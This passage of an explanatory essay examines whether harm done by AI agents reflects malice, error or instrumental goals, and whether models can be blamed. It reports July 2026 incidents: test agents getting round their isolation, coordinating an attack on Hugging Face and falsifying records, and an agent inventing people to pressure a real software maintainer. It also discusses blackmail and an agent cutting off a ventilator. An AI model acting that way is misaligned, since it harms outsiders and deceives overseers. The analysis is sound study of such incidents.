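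When the researchers extracted the vector from dialogues or stories instead of descriptions of Alex, they got quite different directions, each of which could make the model's text more evil, so evil is not stored in a single place in the network. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, studied a more complicated form of steering that combines several operations. When they removed the part that was supposed to filter out a trait and kept the rest, many individual answers changed, but they found no consistent difference in how strongly the trait showed. They did not run this comparison for evil, but there too, a change in behaviour after steering shows only that the intervention as a whole had an effect. Researchers need further comparisons to learn which part was responsible.

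With those comparisons, persona vectors could help to explain a case of blackmail. If the "evil" direction was strongly active when the model wrote its threat, and suppressing only that direction made the threat disappear, this would suggest that the model was malicious or portraying a villain. If the model still made the threat with the direction suppressed, it would be more likely that the model was using blackmail as a means to an end.

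### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Incoherent failure predicts that a model will do different things when it repeats the same task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

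Suppose three agents each prepare the same £100 electricity bill four times. The table uses squared errors, the simplest version of the measure.

| Agent | Bills (£) | Average (£) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 120, 120, 120 | 120 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 80, 120, 80, 120 | 100 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 1 |
| C | 104, 128, 104, 128 | 116 | 256 | 144 | 400 | 0.36 |

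All three agents are equally inaccurate, but only A looks as if it might be trying to overcharge the customer. B looks careless, and C looks like a mixture of the two.

Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were less consistent, though about as accurate.

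Making models larger did not reliably solve the problem. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but, less clearly, more inconsistent on the hardest. Averaging many answers did help, because the average of ten answers has about a tenth of the variance of a single answer. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a threat by email.

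The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. But they note that their tasks had clear right answers, so the models had been trained towards roughly the right thing. If developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The models in the study are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

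Neither part of the error corresponds neatly to a motive. Agent A might overcharge everyone because its price list is out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car-wash question wrong every time Jo gave it the question alone, and nobody thinks it was doing so deliberately.

A model that behaves inconsistently may still act with a purpose. Suppose a model attempts the same task 100 times and blackmails someone in eight of them. If blackmail counts as 1 and good behaviour as 0, the average is 0.08. The squared bias is 0.0064 and the variance is 0.0736, so variance makes up 92 per cent of the error, and this share is the model's error-incoherence. Yet the model may have planned the blackmail carefully in each of the eight attempts. Error-incoherence is good evidence about whether a model has the same goal every time, but much weaker evidence about whether it has a goal on a particular occasion.

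### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators, with one from Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and chains of thought.

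OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Some of the tasks were mistakenly impossible, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

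The agents seem to have done harm as a means to an end. The impossible tasks provide a rough version of the experiment with a harmless option, since agents that could pass honestly had less reason to cheat. Malice would explain the attack only if the agents wanted Hugging Face to suffer, and the motive that METR describes doesn't involve the company's suffering. Incoherent failure is also a poor explanation, because hundreds of agents divided up work over several days.

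The attack was also based on a mistake. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. They didn't submit these answers because they thought the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Their mistake doesn't make the attack an accident or show that they lacked skill.

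Some of the evidence doesn't fit a simple desire to pass. Agents sometimes took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others. Perhaps their goal was for the group to succeed, or perhaps the messages led the network to portray loyal members of a team. The tone was sometimes like an adventure story. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its chain of thought when it discovered the message board.

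The agents also joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. If they really understood this, they resemble the callously indifferent clerk, who could be malicious in the English legal sense without bearing anyone ill will. At least one agent refused to take part and, in its reasoning, described the others' actions as malicious.

Investigators had to infer all this from records that are not entirely reliable. A chain of thought can leave out what influenced a model, and some of these agents had tried to falsify the records of their work. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, though it says they are often unreliable.

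Repeating the events under different conditions would provide better evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then test, for example, whether agents still attack anyone when told truthfully how the scoring works.

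### The agent that pressured a maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), where Summerfield and his colleagues work, had its own incident later the same month. It ran hacking tests 122 times with several models. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unapproved actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without some of its usual safeguards.

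In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a publicly developed software project. It invented people online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to approve the code. Scientific American reports that the agents were trying to complete their assigned challenge, and that AISI saw signs of "potentially deceptive" behaviour.

As with Hugging Face, the obvious explanation is that the agent treated a person as an obstacle. If the maintainer had approved the code at once, the agent would have had no reason to apply pressure, whereas a bully might have done so anyway. Nobody has reported testing this.

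The objection that researchers scripted the misconduct is much weaker here than in the blackmail experiment, because AISI set the agent a technical challenge and the maintainer was a real person with no part in it. But the comparison with an actor is still somewhat plausible. The software developer Simon Willison quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought everything was part of the exercise, it was like an actor who fires what he thinks is a prop gun. The model invented people to mislead the maintainer, but that doesn't show it knew the maintainer was real, because a player in a game may also try to fool an imaginary opponent.

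This failure could be coherent even though it occurred in a small share of runs, just as eight cases of blackmail in 100 can each have a purpose. Mythos 5 took most of the actions, but we would need to know how many of the 122 runs used each model before concluding that it was more inclined to act this way.

### Hanlon's razor

Hanlon's razor is the rule of thumb that we should never attribute to malice what stupidity adequately explains. It is named after Robert J. Hanlon, who submitted it to a book of jokes about Murphy's law published in 1980. It is often good advice for judging people. When someone's name is missing from a guest list, the host is more likely to have been careless than spiteful, and a wrong accusation could end a friendship.

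The rule depends on how common malice is and on what counts as an adequate explanation. Suppose that out of 100,000 threatening messages from chatbots, 99,000 are random failures and 1,000 serve some purpose. Suppose also that one in 1,000 random threats mentions a real secret of the victim's, and half of the purposeful ones do. Then 99 random threats and 500 purposeful ones will mention a real secret, so a threat that mentions one has an 83 per cent chance of being purposeful, even though only 1 per cent of all the threats are.

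Hanlon's razor applies well to the message in which a chatbot told a Michigan student to die. It served no obvious goal and came in the middle of a conversation about homework. It could have been a random failure, or the model may have briefly slipped into the voice of a villain. Running the same conversation many times would help show which is more likely.

The razor is less helpful with the two incidents of July 2026. Stupidity doesn't explain the agents' actions well, because they pursued their goals with some skill. There is little evidence of malice either, though the razor might lead someone to infer it. Both incidents are better explained as harm done as a means to an end, which the razor leaves out. People harm each other for this reason too, so the razor is also flawed when applied to them. The omission matters more for language models, because developers train them to reach goals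 and may reward them for the wrong ones.

Misjudging the cause of harm also has different consequences when a model is involved. A false accusation can hurt a host, but it probably can't hurt a model. If a developer dismisses purposeful misconduct as a glitch, every copy of the model may repeat it. Engineers who mistake a glitch for malice, on the other hand, may look for hostile intent when they should be correcting an instruction. For machines, a better rule would be to ask what goal the harm might have served, and who set that goal, before choosing between malice and stupidity.

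### Can models judge malice in people?

Language models also judge people's motives, for instance when they moderate online arguments or assess complaints. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares models' judgements with people's. In its main scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is charging an insurer for treatment that never took place. The doctor keeps quiet, reports it within the clinic, tells the authorities or goes to a newspaper. People and models rate on a six-point scale how much he wanted to do his duty, help others, benefit himself or harm his colleague.

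Google's Gemma 4 12B rated the doctor's wish to harm his colleague between 0.47 and 0.97 points lower than people did. When he reported the fraud, Gemma also rated him as less selfish and more concerned for others than people did. Four recent Claude models showed much the same pattern. But Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet as less dutiful and less caring than people did, so the models don't rate everyone more favorably.

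The difference was greater when nobody suggested possible motives. In a similar scenario about an insurance company, between 8.5 and 16.3 per cent of people wrote that an employee wanted to harm, embarrass or get back at his colleagues. At most 1 per cent of Gemma's answers gave such a motive. When the researchers added a sentence saying the employee had a grudge, that share rose to between 55 and 93 per cent. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

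A model might recognise malice but not mention it, because it was trained to be polite. To test this, Wu and Shi trained probes to detect each motive in Gemma's internal activity. They put the probes' readings and the model's ratings on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. For the wish to harm, the two were close. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the internal reading was 0.10 and the rating was −0.02, a difference that could be due to chance. For duty, the internal reading was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18. Gemma's ratings therefore didn't seem to leave out malice that it had detected internally, but they were higher for duty than its internal activity indicated. A probe can miss information that the network stores in another form, and the researchers could look inside only this one fairly small model.

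We don't know whether this makes language models worse judges of malice. Nobody can know the true motives of an imaginary doctor, and people may be wrong about them. Wu and Shi point out that psychologists associate seeing too much hostility in others with aggression in children and with paranoia. A model that attributes a grudge only when there is some sign of one might be fairer than a person who assumes a grudge without any sign.

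But malicious people often don't reveal their motive. A manager who wants to humiliate an employee will rarely write that down, and a model that assumes good intentions could miss it. The same tendency could affect research on AI, since language models scored the "evil" texts for persona vectors and read most of the records of the Hugging Face attack. The risk is probably smaller for texts about a character who openly enjoys causing pain than for an agent's record that never states a motive. Wu and Shi's scenarios are about people who may be exposing wrongdoing, so they don't show whether models are equally charitable to bullies or to other models. Researchers could test this with cases in which other evidence, such as private messages that surfaced later, reveals the motive. People and models would judge the conduct without seeing that evidence.

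## Can a language model be blamed for what it does?

A three-year-old who is angry with her brother may hit him with a toy train because she wants to hurt him, perhaps even out of malice. Her parents will tell her off, but they won't blame her as they would an adult. So even proof that an AI agent harmed someone on purpose wouldn't show that it deserves blame. The agent must also be the kind of thing we can properly blame, and philosophers disagree about what that takes.

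### Resentment and the demand for goodwill

If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt much more. Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) uses this example to argue that blame is a response to other people's attitudes. We demand some goodwill from each other. We resent people who show us ill will or indifference, and we feel grateful to people who help us because they wish us well. Indignation is resentment on someone else's behalf, and guilt is what we feel when we fail to meet the demand ourselves. When we forgive someone, we accept that he has disowned the attitude behind his act, and we give up our resentment.

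Strawson distinguishes two grounds for suspending resentment. The first concerns the act, as when we say "He didn't know" or "It was the only way". These pleas, which include both excuses and justifications, suggest that the person didn't lack goodwill, so we stop resenting this injury but would still resent him for others. The second ground, which philosophers now call an exemption, concerns the person, as when we say "He's only a child" or learn that someone is severely deluded. We then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. We may fear or pity him, but we can't resent him or really quarrel with him.

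Engineers who retrain a model after an incident are taking the objective attitude towards it. We can take the same attitude towards ordinary adults, for instance out of curiosity or to get relief from a difficult relationship, so the engineers' attitude doesn't show that the model is exempt from blame. The model is exempt only if it is incapable of ordinary relationships, perhaps because it has no moral sense and can't feel guilt.

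Letras Libres' *¿Pueden ser responsables las máquinas?* (2023) cites research showing that people tend to ascribe some responsibility to autonomous robots. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) describes Victoria McGeer's comparison of being responsible to being fashionable, which depends entirely on the norms of fashion. The comparison suggests that if our practices settle who is responsible, a model could become responsible because enough people blamed it.

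The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza object that this confuses being responsible with being held responsible. According to Shoemaker (2017), they think a society that blamed people with profound intellectual disabilities would be mistaken. This is a good objection to the comparison with fashion, but it is less clear that it works against Strawson, who thinks we take the objective attitude towards some people because we see them as unable to have ordinary relationships. We can be wrong about whether a person or a language model is able to have such relationships.

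### Three forms of responsibility

Children and people with some mental disorders seem responsible in some ways and not in others. To explain this, David Shoemaker's *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) distinguishes three forms of responsibility. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability involves judging someone's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others.

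Shoemaker illustrates answerability and accountability with a married couple. Every year Martha hints at what she would like for their anniversary, but George gives her carnations, which she dislikes. She is disappointed and eventually stops hinting. In a second story, she discovers he has been having affairs and swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks Martha holds George answerable for the carnations but accountable for the affairs, because the affairs violate a basic demand of their marriage.

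We can apply all three forms to the electricity company's agent, which predicted that a customer would probably die and then cut off his ventilator over a £90 debt:

- *Attributability.* The act must express something the agent deeply cares about. If the agent put debts before lives in many different cases, this would be some evidence that it did. If a small change to its instructions reversed the decision, we would have learned little about its character.
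- *Answerability.* The agent must have acted on its judgement of the reasons, so that it makes sense to ask it to justify itself. It will certainly produce an answer, but models often leave out what influenced them.
- *Accountability.* The agent must have been able to see the customer's life as making a demand on it. Only then would his family's resentment be appropriate. This is the hardest condition for a model to meet if such regard requires emotions.

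Smith's (2012) reply, which has the same main title, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only form of moral responsibility. Suppose Martha loses her temper over George's choice of carnations and asks him why he bothers. Nothing about George has changed, so he can't have acquired a new form of responsibility. His affairs are just a more serious failure than his choice of flowers. Smith also points out that we don't call someone a coward if obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps her indoors, and thinks this is because we don't consider her answerable for her fear.

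If Smith is right, it may be easier for a model to be responsible, because Smith's condition doesn't include feelings. The agent would need to have judged that the debt mattered more than the customer's life. But this would have to be a real judgement, not just a sentence in its chain of thought.

### Weak sympathy and extreme wrongs

We make allowances for a child who can't yet sympathise fully with other people, but a sociopath's lack of sympathy makes us angrier with him. Wilby (2023), in *Sinful AI*, explains this by arguing that different acts require different amounts of sympathy, and concludes that some AI systems could do evil. The argument has six steps:

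1. An agent is responsible to the extent that it can take part in our practice of holding each other responsible.
2. The sympathy it needs for this depends on the act. Helping an unusually vulnerable person may take exceptional sympathy, but it takes very little to see that torture is wrong.
3. So an agent with weak sympathy may be excused for lesser wrongs but not for torture.
4. A hybrid AI, which takes only a partial part in the practice, could be good at working out how to reach its goals but have weak sympathy.
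5. Weak sympathy would make it more capable of extreme harm, but would be enough to make it responsible for that harm.
6. So it would be capable of extreme evil.

The argument depends on the difference between having little sympathy and having none. Suppose we could measure sympathy on a scale from 0 to 10. We might blame someone for forgetting a friend's birthday only if he scored at least 5, but blame him for torture if he scored at least 1. Someone who scored 2 would be excused for forgetting the birthday but blameworthy for torture, as Wilby says, while someone who scored 0 would be excused for both. Wilby first describes the sociopath as incapable of any sympathetic regard, but the argument works only if the sociopath has a little. A language model might well have none, even if it writes sympathetic sentences.

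Wilby could reply that an agent only has to recognise the harm, and that the electricity company's agent did predict that the customer would die. But if recognition is enough, feelings no longer matter. The best language models can recognise quite subtle harms, so they would be responsible for many lesser wrongs too, and wouldn't be the hybrids that the argument describes.

It is also unclear which forms of responsibility a hybrid has. Wilby first suggests that AI might be accountable and answerable for its acts, but that those acts might not be attributable to it. Later he says that a self-driving car might be answerable but not accountable, because its acts don't come from its "deep self", though he defines that as a lack of attributability.

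Wilby thinks hybrids are more likely than fully autonomous systems to be capable of extreme evil, because the latter would be better integrated into our moral practices. He therefore recommends integrating AI fully. But many people who took part in atrocities were well integrated into ordinary life. Integration may make an agent less likely to do evil without making it less capable of it. An autonomous system might also understand our practices perfectly and reject them.

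### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines zombies that give to charity, insult people and betray their friends. She argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents, because moral agents must understand what it means to hurt someone, and this requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. If a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, the zombie may move, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the reason the woman gave, because it has never felt pain.

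Véliz also argues that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with reasons, and that a killer robot can't reconsider its purpose and become a pacifist. This argument is less convincing in 2026 than in 2021, because a language model often changes its plan when a user gives it a reason. At least one agent objected to the attack on Hugging Face and refused to join it. The agent may only have been portraying a principled character, but software can now at least produce objections to a task and act on them. Véliz's case therefore depends mainly on her claim about sentience.

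Semler (2025) replies in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that an agent without experiences could still act intentionally, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing pain is bad. Similarly, we can see that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

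Véliz could answer that we know what at least some pain feels like. In her view, people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they have felt other pain. Semler doubts that such experience explains our understanding. Having felt ordinary sadness doesn't make someone understand depression, and a person with depression might object to the claim that it does. Semler thinks that anyone who requires sentience must explain why a small amount of experience makes such a difference.

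Semler bases a test of moral understanding on a list of abilities proposed by the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving the explanation in one's own words and applying it to similar cases. We could explain to the electricity company's agent why it shouldn't have cut off power to the ventilator, then give it the file of a customer who needs a fridge for her insulin. It should recognise that the same reason applies, and that it would no longer apply if she had moved house and taken the insulin with her. An agent might pass this test without feeling anything.

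Semler then imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers compensation. It is hard to say why the zombie's lack of feeling should free it from responsibility. But Semler accepts that theories based on emotions, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's, may still exclude the zombie. The argument is about what is possible, and Semler says that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that all artificial systems are still a long way from being moral agents.

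### The comparison with psychopaths

Psychopaths provide a rough test of these theories, because they can be highly intelligent but show little remorse or sympathy. Véliz thinks they are not full moral agents. Since they can feel pain, she concludes that sentience, though necessary for moral agency, may not be enough. If a lack of moral emotions exempts psychopaths from blame, it should also exempt a machine with no emotions.

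Semler distinguishes cognitive empathy, the ability to work out what someone feels, from affective empathy, the ability to share the feeling. Psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. They may still be moral agents, though bad ones, or they may be exempt from blame because they govern their own behaviour poorly, a problem that a machine without feelings might not have.

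The philosopher Gary Watson struggled to settle on a view of the serial killer Robert Harris. As Wilby explains, Watson thought that Harris was evil partly because he was outside the moral community, but being outside it also seems to excuse a young child. Meyer (2016) argues that an agent can be responsible in one way and not in another, and uses the psychopath as a test case. This would explain why we are inclined both to condemn psychopaths and to exempt them.

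Even if psychopaths are to blame for what they do, it doesn't follow that language models are. A psychopath has interests of his own, can suffer and can usually remember what he did. We don't know whether a language model has interests or can suffer, and it may have no record of a previous conversation.

### Punishment and remorse

Véliz thinks punishing a robot would be "mere staging". Locking it in a cell wouldn't punish it, because it doesn't value its freedom. But a correction can work even if nobody deserves blame. Developers can retrain or delete a model, which may prevent further harm, just as repairing a faulty lift does. Letras Libres points out that we sometimes punish animals without considering them morally responsible.

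An agent that can't be punished can still be blameworthy. We still blame a murderer who has died, though we can't punish him. Semler makes a similar point about praise. Praise can't make an agent happy if it can't feel happiness, but what the agent did may still be praiseworthy.

Remorse raises a different problem. For Strawson, asking for forgiveness includes disowning one's attitude for the future. A chatbot can write a moving apology, but in the next conversation the same network may treat someone else in the same way. If developers then retrain it, they have made the change, not the chatbot. An agent with a lasting memory could record the customer's death and check every later file for medical notes without anyone telling it to. This would be much better evidence than an apology that it had disowned what it did, though we still wouldn't know whether it felt sorry.

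### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi and Sanders, whose concept of "artificial evil" doesn't require a mind, offer a middle position. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is "morally accountable" for something good or evil if it is the source of it, but it is morally responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. (Shoemaker uses "accountable" almost the other way round, for the form of responsibility that makes resentment appropriate.)

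This position is useful to investigators, who can trace the attack on Hugging Face to particular agents without first settling whether those agents have beliefs or intentions. Véliz objects that calling something a moral agent already implies that it is open to praise and blame. She adds that a tornado can also act without human help, so that ability isn't enough to make something a moral agent.

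Her objection seems right about the word "moral". The company could trace a power cut to a faulty switch and replace the switch, but nobody would call the switch morally accountable. Similarly, if the customer's death is traced to the agent, his family learns what caused it but not whom to blame.

### Who answers for the harm?

If a human clerk had cut off the ventilator, she might have faced a trial. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with people who act on someone else's behalf. Such a person has the authority her instructions give her and any she can reasonably take them to imply. Suppose her employer tells her to spend up to $100 on sending a document and she spends $150. If this exceeds her authority, she must pay the extra $50 herself. A software agent can't pay a fine or go to prison, so the threat of a penalty doesn't restrain it and somebody else has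 to bear the cost.

Riedl and Desai distinguish several ways AI agents can go wrong. An agent may exceed its user's wishes, as when a shopping bot bought a dozen eggs for $31.43. A user may deliberately use an agent to harm others. Or an agent may serve the company that provides it at the user's expense. For example, it might find an item for $425 but buy it for $450 because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller.

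In the ventilator case, who is to blame depends on what each person knew and did:

| What happened | Who is to blame |
|---|---|
| The electricity company let the agent disconnect people without a check for medical notes | The deployer |
| The developer's tests showed that the model ignored such notes, and it sold the model without a warning | The developer |
| An employee told the agent to ignore the notes | The user |

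In July 2026, an agent in a UK AI Security Institute test invented people to put pressure on a software maintainer. Responsibility for the incident was divided. The institute ran the test and Anthropic had developed the model, so we can ask what each could have done to prevent it.

Some philosophers worry that AI creates responsibility gaps. Sven Nyholm, whom Wilby quotes, describes them as cases where it seems someone should be responsible for a serious outcome, but it is unclear who, if anybody, is. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* separates cases where it is hard to find out who was at fault from true gaps, where there is nobody to hold to account, and disputes that AI creates true gaps. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the first kind, because people at OpenAI set up the flawed test, even if it takes an investigation to establish who made which mistake and whether they were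 careless.

A true gap in blame still seems possible. If everyone involved took reasonable care, the model failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the model wasn't responsible either, nobody would be to blame for the harm. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes responsibility for past actions from the responsibilities that come with a role. An electricity company could have a duty to compensate the customer's family and make its system safer even if it had done nothing wrong. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm also becomes weaker with each incident. After July 2026, a company that deploys similar agents can hardly say that nobody knew they might attack outsiders or deceive strangers to complete a task.

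### Does blaming the model protect people?

Véliz warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape blame and become more reckless. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury calls this shift of blame "moral outsourcing". Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) quotes a talk in which she points out that people describe AI systems as racist, but nobody says "my racist toaster". Similarly, a company might say that its agent "went rogue" without mentioning who gave the agent access to the electricity supply.

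This is a reason to be careful about what we say, but it isn't evidence that models are blameless. A claim can be true even if companies would find it convenient. Blaming a machine also doesn't have to reduce the blame on people. If someone hires a killer, we blame both, and the killer's guilt doesn't reduce his employer's. If the electricity company's agent were to blame for the customer's death, the company would still have to explain why it gave such an agent the power to cut him off.
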